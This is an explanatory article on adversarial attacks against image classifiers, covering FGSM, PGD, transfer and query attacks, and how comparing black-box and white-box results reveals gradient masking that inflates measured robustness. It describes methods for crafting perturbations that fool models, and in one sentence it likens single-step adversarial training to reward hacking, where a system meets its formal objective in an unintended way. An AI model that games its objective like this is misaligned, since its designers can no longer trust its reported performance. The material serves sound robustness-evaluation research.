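# Comparing black-box and white-box attacks to detect gradient masking

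## Adversarial examples, attacks and gradient masking

Gradient masking is a property of some machine-learning models that makes them look more robust against manipulated inputs than they are. Researchers usually measure robustness by searching for small changes to test inputs that make the model err, and counting how often the search fails. The most common searches follow the model's gradient, the set of derivatives that show whether raising or lowering each input value increases the model's error. If the gradient doesn't help find harmful changes, the search fails and the model passes the test, whether or not such changes exist. One way to detect this is to attack the same model again without using its gradient and compare the results. The terms for these attacks come mostly from research on image classifiers.

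### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, scores each class, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a deep network mislabel an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximizing the network's prediction error. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual formal definition. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if it is at most a distance $\epsilon$ from a natural input $x$ and the model misclassifies it, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Some papers also require that the model classify $x$ correctly.

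For images the usual distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common budget is 8/255. Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so this budget lets the attacker change every value in the image at once by up to eight levels. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. Papers that keep the original scale write the same budget as $\epsilon = 8$. Other papers use the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which allows larger changes if they fall on few pixels. A budget in one norm is not comparable with the same number in another.

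*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. A linear model computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, as in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, has 3,072 values. With a budget of 8/255, or eight intensity levels per value, the score rises by about 96 times the average weight, although each value contributes on average only 0.031 times that weight. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

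Once the budget is fixed, the attack error rate is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies under a given attack, and robust accuracy is 100% minus that rate. If a model still labels 460 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, the attack error rate is 54% and the robust accuracy 46%. What an evaluator would like to know is how the model fares against the best possible attack. Carlini and colleagues write one version of this as the worst-case loss,

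$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(h(x'),y)\right],$$

where $h$ is the model, $y$ the correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distance and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct class a lower score. The maximum runs over every image within the budget, and finding it exactly is usually intractable. So a measured robust accuracy reflects the attacks that somebody happened to try. The true figure on those images can be lower, never higher.

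### Two gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates the maximum with a single step:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x),y)\big).$$

The term $\nabla_x L$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Training uses derivatives to adjust the model's parameters and lower the loss, whereas the attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The sign function reduces each derivative to its direction, +1 or −1, and multiplying by $\epsilon$ gives every pixel the largest allowed change. The attack then clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this step raises the loss as much as any allowed change can. For a deep network it is an approximation, which is good only if the loss is nearly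 linear for changes up to $\epsilon$.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, drops that assumption and takes many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss. The projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel's change from the original image to at most $\epsilon$. Evaluators usually start from a random point within the budget and often repeat the attack from several such points.

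Taking more steps can make an attack stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 model on PGD examples with a budget of 8 levels. The model labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The model and budget were the same for all three attacks, so the differences came from the search. The researchers also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum loss on models like theirs, but not that it does so on models whose loss surface has a different shape.

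### What the attacker may use

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which need the parameters of the defended model (the model whose robustness is being tested). Evaluators grant this access even when the parameters would be secret in deployment. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A black-box attack does not need the model's parameters. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they require, and this scheme is still the standard one.

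| Attack | What the attacker uses | How the search works |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Parameters of the defended model | Follows the gradient of its loss |
| Transfer | A surrogate model | Crafts a perturbation on the surrogate and applies it unchanged to the defended model |
| Score-based query | The defended model's class scores | Tries small changes and estimates from the scores which ones help |
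| Decision-based query | The defended model's chosen label only | Starts from a large change that already alters the label, then shrinks it |

Papers also call the defended model the target, victim or oracle, and the surrogate the substitute or source model. Some attacks fit two rows. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues assumed an attacker who can see only labels. They sent synthetic inputs to a network that the company MetaMind hosted online, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and used the surrogate to craft perturbations. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the perturbed inputs. This counts as a transfer attack because the perturbations came from the surrogate, even though training the surrogate took queries.

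Black-box attacks differ in how much they depend on the shape of the defended model's loss. A score-based attack typically estimates a gradient by comparing scores at nearby inputs, and Brendel and colleagues point out that a plateau around the input makes both this estimate and the gradient itself uninformative. A decision-based attack only needs the predicted label to change somewhere, so it doesn't depend on the slope.

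### Why perturbations transfer

Transfer attacks rely on different models sharing weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that a perturbation computed for one network also fooled another trained on a different subset of the data. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture that differed only in their random seed. They optimized perturbations on some of the networks and tried them on the others, where the success rate was similar or slightly lower. Their budgets started at 0.25, far above the usual 8/255, so these rates are weak evidence about attacks in the usual setting. Their more general explanation is that networks that learn from similar data with similar losses end up with similar mappings from pixels to labels, even if their internal representations differ. When they perturbed an inner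 layer instead of the pixels, the attack hardly transferred.

Papernot and colleagues had given a more specific intuition, which starts from the FGSM formula. The perturbation depends on the model only through the signs of its gradient. Two models with the same signs at every pixel would yield the same perturbation, and two models with unrelated signs would yield unrelated ones. The conjecture is that for similar models the signs are highly correlated. To test it on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the researchers computed three frequencies for each pixel: how often the surrogate's gradient was positive ($p$), how often the defended model's was ($q$), and how often both were at once ($r$). If the two were independent, $r$ would equal $pq$. A chi-square statistic adds up the departures from that equality over all pixels,

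$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j}\frac{(r_{ij}N - p_{ij}q_{ij}N)^2}{p_{ij}q_{ij}N},$$

with $N$ the number of images. For the surrogates they tried it came to between 61,403 and 88,813, against 596 for randomly generated signs. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and surrogates whose perturbations transferred less well also agreed with the defended model on fewer pixels. The test treats pixels as independent of one another, which neighbouring pixels are not, so its tiny p-values deserve less weight than the sheer size of the gap. And a correlation in signs does not prove that the correlation causes transfer. Papernot and colleagues present it as an intuition and leave the formal treatment to others.

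Adversarial examples crafted on one model often fail against another. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) crafted perturbations on a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, using ten steps of iterative FGSM (in effect PGD without the random start) and a budget of 16/255. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of images against the ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and 7.5% against a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also found that transfer depends heavily on how the two models are related, for instance on whether they share a backbone or training data. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor choice of surrogate rather than a robust target.

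### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model that "does not have useful gradients". Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example and has no gradient to follow. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a defence as masking its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Masking can be an unintended side effect of a training method or an extra processing step, and it usually takes one of three forms.

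The gradient may vanish. If a model is so confident that the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, the loss and its derivatives are zero. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the derivatives, so they still work when the gradient is small, but when it rounds to zero its sign is also zero and the image doesn't change. *SoK*, a 2016 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a model whose output is flat around each training point and changes to a wrong label a little further out. An attacker on the flat part cannot tell which direction to try. Defensively distilled models, discussed in their own section below, are the classic case.

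The gradient may also be large and point the wrong way, because the loss bends sharply close to the input. For example, suppose a model has a single input value, moving it by $t$ changes the loss by $t - t^3$, and the budget allows any $t$ between −2 and 2. At the starting point the slope is +1, so FGSM moves to $t = 2$, where the loss has fallen by 6. At $t = -2$ it would have risen by 6. PGD in small steps from the same starting point stops at a local maximum near $t = 0.58$, where the loss is up by less than 0.4. Started from a random point, it reaches $t = -2$ about a third of the time. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found sharp curvature of this kind in an image classifier that others had trained on single-step attacks. Its gradients were larger than those of the ordinary version of the same network, with an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10.

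Finally, the gradient may not exist, or may be random. Rounding is the simplest case. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes it in heavily quantized networks, which store their numbers with few bits: the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so standard gradients carry no information, but perturbations from a full-precision surrogate still work. If a defence adds random noise to each input, the gradient from one run depends on that run's noise and may be wrong for the next. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows necessarily from a defence's design. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks got past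 six of these completely and the seventh partly.

In all of these forms, masking hides adversarial examples without removing them. Carlini and colleagues stress that a gradient attack can fail even when the space of adversarial perturbations has not shrunk. A model can be both somewhat robust and masked, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) accordingly treats masking as a matter of degree. The defence that Zhang and colleagues examined shows how many adversarial examples masking can hide. It adds noise to the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% at a budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues traced the masking to the noise and to the rule for combining predictions, built attacks that got around both, and reduced robust accuracy to 10.9%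 on the same model. AutoAttack had therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for about half of the 100 test images.

Researchers still encounter gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, from November 2026, compares PGD with SPSA, a query attack that estimates the gradient from a few random probes. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly every model, as expected of an attack with less information. The exception was a model labelled Laplace RFC, which the paper takes as a sign of gradient masking in that model.

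## Why a weaker attacker should not do better

A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, plus the model's parameters, so its best available attack must be at least as strong. If a transfer or query attack beats PGD on the same model, images and budget, then PGD has missed adversarial examples, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. That much follows logically, but evaluators usually also conclude that the model masks its gradients, which is an inference about the cause and can be wrong.

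### The subset argument

Anyone who holds the parameters can compute the model's output for any input, and can therefore run every query attack with no limit on the number of queries. The same person can train a surrogate, craft perturbations on it and try them on the defended model. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of attacks open to the white-box attacker, $\mathcal{B}$ the set open to the black-box attacker, and $R(a)$ the attack error rate of attack $a$. Because $\mathcal{B}$ is a subset of $\mathcal{W}$,

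$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{W}} R(a)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{B}} R(a).$$

If an evaluator runs PGD ($w$) and a transfer attack ($b$) and finds that $R(b) > R(w)$, then $w$ was not the best white-box attack, because $b$ is also in $\mathcal{W}$.

The inequality doesn't depend on the attacker using gradients. "White-box" describes what the attacker may use, although most evaluations report one or two gradient attacks under that name. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use the wider meaning in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They broke thirteen published defences and advise a white-box attacker to pick whichever algorithm optimizes the loss best. In some cases this was a score-based or decision-based attack, because the loss was hard to differentiate.

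### Obscurity and its lower bound

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a name to what an attack misses. They start from two quantities. The true adversarial risk, which they write $L$, is the expected worst-case loss defined earlier. The measured risk $\hat L$ is the expected loss at the input that a particular attack $f$ returns:

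$$\hat L(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y)\big].$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $\hat L$ is simply the attack error rate. The model's obscurity to the attack is the difference,

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

A model's obscurity to an attack $f$ is large if the model has many adversarial examples that $f$ fails to find. The same model can therefore be obscure to PGD but not to a query attack.

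Nobody can usually compute $L$, but a second attack gives a bound. If an attack $b$ stays within the budget, the loss at the input it returns cannot exceed the worst-case loss. Hence $\hat L(\theta,b)\le L(\theta)$, and subtracting $\hat L(\theta,w)$ from both sides gives

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,w)\;\ge\;\hat L(\theta,b)-\hat L(\theta,w).$$

In words, the black-box error rate minus the white-box error rate is a lower bound on what the white-box attack missed.

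Suppose that PGD fools a model on 380 of 1,000 images and a transfer attack with the same budget fools it on 530. PGD alone gives a robust accuracy of 62%. The lower bound on obscurity is 53 − 38 = 15 percentage points, so the true robust accuracy on these images is at most 47%, and it could be zero. If the transfer attack had fooled the model on only 300 images, the bound would have been −8 points, which is uninformative because obscurity is never negative. Comparing the attacks image by image can raise the bound.

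The bound holds for any pair of attacks, including pairs where only the black-box attack fails. Uesato and colleagues tested a denoising network that had won a competition on defences. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75% against perturbations transferred from the undefended classifier and 0% against PGD run through the denoiser and classifier together, so its obscurity to the transfer attack was 75 points.

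### Other causes of a reversal

Gradient masking is a property of the model. A reversal can also come from the way the evaluator ran the attacks or compared them.

Unequal budgets are the most damaging of these causes because they invalidate the subset argument. If the transfer attack may change each pixel by 16/255 and PGD only by 8/255, the transfer attack can use perturbations that PGD is not allowed to use. The bound then fails, and the reported robustness may be correct. Different norms, different test images, or clipping in only one of the attacks can have the same effect. An early result mixed budgets in this way. Papernot and colleagues trained a classifier to resist perturbations of size 0.15, and up to 71.25% of the examples they crafted on a surrogate still fooled it. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this attack only worked with perturbations larger than those used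 in training.

The remaining causes leave the first conclusion standing. The robust accuracy is still too high, but the fault lies in the attack:

- **Too few steps.** Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, mention two defences whose evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, gradient attacks generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps to converge, according to Carlini and colleagues, and in some cases even a million have been necessary. A badly chosen step size can also stop the search early.
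- **A poor loss.** In their 2020 paper Tramèr and colleagues found evaluations that maximized a loss which was not a good proxy for misclassification. Such an attack may fail even with a perfect optimizer.
- **A bug.** Pintor and colleagues found one in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, then the four most-used libraries for these attacks. The code returned the last image of the search even if it did not fool the model and an earlier one had. The attack had found an adversarial example and thrown it away.
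- **An incomplete attack.** Some evaluators remove a component that has no gradient, such as JPEG compression, and attack what is left. Pintor and colleagues observe that this is really a transfer attack, with a simplified copy of the defence as the surrogate.

There is no sharp line between gradient masking and a poor choice of loss, because every gradient is the gradient of some loss. For example, if a model is so confident that its loss rounds to zero, the usual attack can stall. The raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities, may still have usable gradients, so an attack on those scores can succeed. One can say either that the model masks its gradients or that the attacker chose the wrong loss. Pintor and colleagues accordingly put obfuscated gradients among the failures that depend on both the loss and the model. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, but not whether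 the reported robustness was too high.

### Why masking is the leading suspect

On an ordinary model, black-box attacks are at a large disadvantage. Perturbations usually lose much of their effect when they move to another network, as the ResNet-50 experiment above showed, and Carlini and colleagues report that query attacks often need more than 100,000 queries. Even a slightly mistuned PGD attack will therefore normally still do better. If a black-box attack beats it, something must have removed most of the white-box attack's advantage, which is the gradient. Masking makes the gradient less useful but leaves the adversarial examples where other attacks can find them. A serious bug can also remove the advantage, so the reversal is good evidence of masking but not proof.

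A surrogate's gradient can be a better guide for FGSM than the defended model's own. Where the defended model's loss bends sharply near the input, its gradient is misleading, as described above. The surrogate's loss doesn't have this bend, but the two models often share adversarial directions further from the input.

In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of a digit classifier trained on FGSM examples as they moved an image along two directions, the sign of the classifier's own gradient and the sign of a second network's gradient. Very close to the original image, the classifier's own gradient raised the loss more sharply. Farther away, the loss varied very little along that direction, while following the second network's gradient led to a misclassified image. The classifier's gradient was correct as a derivative but useless over the distance that the attack had to cover. They had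 chosen an image on which the transfer attack succeeded, so the plot shows the mechanism but not how often it occurs.

The same thing can happen when the loss is flat. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes a model that kept 14.04% accuracy under white-box FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and less under a black-box attack. On an image that only the black-box attack caused the model to misclassify, the loss started at about zero and the model's own gradient gave no meaningful direction. Following the gradients used for the black-box attack raised the loss easily.

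Query attacks can get past a bend in a different way. Many of them estimate a slope by comparing the loss at two points a finite distance apart,

$$\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta},$$

where $v$ is a direction and $\delta$ the length of the probe. In the earlier one-pixel example, a shift of $t$ changed the loss by $t-t^3$. The derivative at the start was +1, which sent FGSM the wrong way. The formula gives $1-\delta^2$. With a short probe of $\delta = 0.1$ the estimate is 0.99, no better than the derivative. With $\delta = 1.5$ it is −1.25, which correctly points towards $t=-2$, where the loss is highest. Uesato and colleagues draw the same contrast between analytic gradients and methods that measure finite changes. It follows that a query attack with very short probes may inherit the very masking it is supposed to reveal.

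### From a paradox to a checklist

Papernot and colleagues reported in 2016 that adversarial examples transferred from a surrogate model overcome defences that mask gradients. The following year, Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained on single-step attacks resisted FGSM examples crafted on them better than those crafted on other models. They called this "paradoxical" because the white-box attacker is stronger, and advised researchers always to test new defences on transferred examples.

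In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed black-box attacks beating white-box ones as one of five signs of masked gradients, and supported it with the subset argument. The other four are that single-step attacks beat iterative ones, that attacks with an unlimited budget don't reach 100% success, that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and that a larger budget doesn't bring more success. All five apply the idea that more information, more computation or a larger budget should never hurt an attacker. Athalye and colleagues add that the signs may not fit every case of masking.

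A year later Carlini and colleagues turned the advice into a checklist. They advise evaluators to run at least one gradient-free attack and a transfer attack from a similar model, check that both succeed less often than the white-box attack, and look closely at any images where either one succeeds and the white-box attack fails. In one place they call a higher black-box success rate "strong evidence for gradient masking", but elsewhere they write that it "often indicates" masking. The second wording seems safer because the result can have other causes.

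The first item on the checklist is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defences satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest known defences, including the PGD-trained models of Mądry and colleagues, do not.

### Why the argument does not run backwards

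Many papers now run the test routinely and treat a pass as evidence that their gradients are sound. Two 2025 papers on spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, go through the five signs. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* presents them as a table with ticks, and *MPD-SGR* concludes that there is no gradient obfuscation. *Fluently Lying* (2026), on object detectors, calls transfer attacks that beat white-box ones the "primary signature" of obfuscated gradients and counts the opposite result as evidence against obfuscation, although it leaves query attacks to future work. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is more careful, describing the fact that its query attack was weaker than all three of its gradient attacks as consistent with the expected behaviour.

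The subset argument compares the best white-box attack with the best black-box attack, but an evaluator has only one particular attack of each kind. If $\hat L(\theta,w)$ is larger than $\hat L(\theta,b)$, the evaluator can conclude only that the true risk is at least $\hat L(\theta,w)$. Both estimates may be far below the true risk.

A black-box attack may do worse than a white-box attack because it is too weak to win on any model, even one with masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* treats SPSA's worse results as confirmation that most of its models have no masking. Its SPSA estimated each gradient from 16 samples, or 32 for one type of model, with probes at most 0.001 long. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of one intensity level, too short to reach past a sizeable bend in the loss surface.

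A white-box attack can also outperform a black-box attack and still be weak. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) tested a published CIFAR-10 defence called Adv-Interp with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The defence kept 73.05% accuracy against PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, but only 45.07% against another gradient attack with the same number of steps. PGD had therefore overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 27.98 percentage points. A transfer attack that left 74% accuracy would have been weaker than PGD, so the defence would have passed a check that only compared the two.

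The better attack is simple. To fool a classifier, an attacker must lower the score of the correct class relative to some wrong class. The gradient of that difference has one part for each score, and if one part is much larger, it determines the direction. The new attack uses one part alone for its first 20 steps, then optimizes the difference. According to the paper, label smoothing, a training method that replaces hard labels with softer ones, may be a common cause of the imbalance. An undefended network trained with label smoothing kept 10.86% accuracy under PGD and 0% under the new attack.

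A pass is still evidence against gradient masking, to the extent that the black-box attack could have found any adversarial examples that PGD missed. Uesato and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model with both methods. SPSA, the black-box attack, reduced its accuracy to 51% and PGD reduced it to 47%. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They call this result "far from conclusive", but it is consistent with the earlier finding that PGD reaches similar losses from many random starts.

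### Testing black-box robustness separately

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) seem to reject the subset argument in *Beware the Black-Box*. They write that in cryptology, a system secure against a white-box attacker is also secure against a black-box one, but that this does not always hold in adversarial machine learning because of gradient masking. They conclude that defences need to be tested against both kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues instead state that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness.

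The two groups mean different things by robustness. Carlini and colleagues are right in the sense that if no possible white-box attack can fool a model on an image within the budget, there is no adversarial example for a black-box attack to find. Mahmood and colleagues are talking about models that have survived the particular gradient attacks run on them, and a transfer attack may well fool such a model.

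Papers also define the attackers differently. In Mahmood and colleagues' table of capabilities, the transfer attackers have training data and the white-box attacker has none, so a white-box attacker might be unable to train the surrogate model that a transfer attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues' 2017 formal definition gives the white-box attacker the training data, the training algorithm and the random seed, so any attack available to a black-box attacker is also available to the white-box attacker. The choice of definition affects which searches are practical, but not whether an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, which depends on the model and the image.

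Mahmood and colleagues' experiments support testing with both black-box and white-box attacks. They trained surrogate models on labels from nine defences, then attacked the defences with perturbations made on the surrogates. On each of two datasets, seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the network's output jump with small changes to the input and destroys the useful gradient. It gave no significant improvement against transfer attacks. They ran no white-box attacks, and their CIFAR-10 perturbation budget was 0.05, well above 8/255, so subtracting their error rates from published white-box figures would not give a bound on obscurity.

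Black-box robustness is also worth measuring for a reason unrelated to masking. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret may want to know how well the model resists attackers who don't have them. Tramèr and colleagues consider black-box robustness a reasonable goal and a more tractable one than white-box security. Their training method made models considerably more robust to transferred perturbations, but iterative white-box attacks still fooled the models about as often as before.

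## Models trained on single-step attacks

Adversarial training adds perturbed images, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. It is among the oldest and most effective defences, but the version that needs the least compute, which perturbs images with a single-step attack, can produce a model whose gradients no longer lead that attack to effective perturbations. Transfer attacks revealed this failure in 2016 and 2017, and researchers now study it under the name catastrophic overfitting.

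### Two ways to pass the training attack

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the model $h$ that minimizes the worst-case loss defined earlier. An attack approximates the worst case by finding an image with high loss, and training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that image. The parameters change after every batch, so the attack has to run again each time, which is slow with PGD. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same CIFAR-10 network in 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 seconds with FGSM.

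With FGSM in place of the exact maximum, the problem becomes

$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(h(x^{\text{adv}}_{\text{FGSM}}),y)\big].$$

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2017 that a sufficiently flexible model can solve this in two very different ways. In the first, no image within the budget has a high loss, so the FGSM image has a low loss too:

$$L(h(x^{\text{adv}}_{\text{FGSM}}),y)\approx\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(h(x'),y)\approx 0.$$

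This model is robust. In the second, which they call degenerate, the loss bends so sharply near the training image that FGSM lands in the wrong place:

$$L(h(x^{\text{adv}}_{\text{FGSM}}),y)\ll\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(h(x'),y).$$

The training loss is low in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor the robust model. The earlier one-pixel model is an example of the second case. FGSM lowers its loss, so training on the resulting image would not correct the model.

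The second solution exists because FGSM computes its perturbation from the model being trained. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the perturbation weaker. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

### Papernot and colleagues' digit classifiers

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that a model trained on single-step attacks erred slightly more often on transferred examples than on white-box ones. Papernot and colleagues measured a much larger difference on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They trained classifiers on both ordinary digits and FGSM examples, then attacked each classifier with FGSM perturbations crafted on the classifier itself and on a surrogate, which they built as in their attack on MetaMind.

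| Training budget | Attack budget | Error, FGSM on the model itself | Error, FGSM from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The subset argument requires only that the two attacks in each row share a budget, so it holds even in the three of four rows where the attack budget exceeds the training budget. For the model trained at 0.15 and attacked at 0.3, FGSM missed adversarial examples on at least 28.4% of the images. For the model trained at 0.3, the black-box attack's lead shrinks to 0.4 percentage points at an attack budget of 0.3, and at 0.4 the white-box attack succeeds far more often.

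Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on small perturbations is a form of gradient masking, which an attacker can evade by using a surrogate model, whereas training on larger perturbations prevents the black-box attack. The conclusion about small perturbations has held up better than the one about larger perturbations.

### Transfer attacks on ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, was a harder test. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on a variant of FGSM called Step-LL. Instead of raising the loss for the correct label, Step-LL lowers the loss for the class that the model considers least likely, $y_{\text{LL}}$:

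$$x^{\text{adv}} = x-\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x),y_{\text{LL}})\big).$$

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the trained network resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. But multi-step perturbations seldom transferred between models, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network would also resist black-box attackers. Their conclusion assumes that a single-step perturbation from another model is no more harmful than one crafted on the network itself.

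Tramèr and colleagues checked that assumption on 10,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/256. They also trained a second network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. The transferred perturbations below come from an undefended Inception v4, which was the strongest or joint-strongest source against all four networks. The next part explains the attacks in the last two columns.

| Defended model | Unaltered images | Step-LL, white-box | Step-LL, transferred | Random step, then Step-LL | Two steps of Step-LL |
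|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the ordinary networks, the white-box attack causes far more errors than the transferred attack, as expected. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the white-box attack adds fewer than five percentage points to the error rate on unaltered images, while the transferred attack adds about fourteen. Attacks transferred from each of the four other source networks cause more errors on this model than the white-box attack does. With 10,000 images, each error rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the 9.7-point gap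 between the white-box and transferred attacks.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" measures the curvature of the loss by dividing the loss that Step-LL, a single-step attack, reached on 1,000 images by the loss that an iterative attack reached. The average ratio was 19% for the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the version trained on single-step attacks. For Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 17% to 8%. The iterative attack only approximates the maximum loss, so the ratios to the true maximum could be lower but not higher. Training also made the single-step and multi-step perturbations less similar in direction, reducing their average cosine similarity from 0.13 to 0.02, which is nearly orthogonal.

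Training did more than make the network resist a familiar attack. It also made the attack produce weaker perturbations. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of images with perturbations crafted on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those with perturbations crafted on the trained version. If the trained network had merely learned to recognize FGSM-like perturbations, the ones crafted on it should have fooled Inception v4 about as often as those crafted on the ordinary network.

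The masking was also uneven across images. For 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 mutually orthogonal perturbations that followed the gradient closely and fooled the model. At the larger perturbation budgets, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others, a split that an average over the test set doesn't show.

### A random step before the gradient step

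If the misleading bend lies close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues call this attack R+FGSM. It first takes a random step of size $\alpha$ and then an FGSM step with what remains of the budget:

$$x' = x+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),\qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x'+(\epsilon-\alpha)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(h(x'),y)\big).$$

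The normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$ only supplies a random sign for each pixel. The total change stays within $\epsilon$, and the attack needs one gradient computation, as FGSM does.

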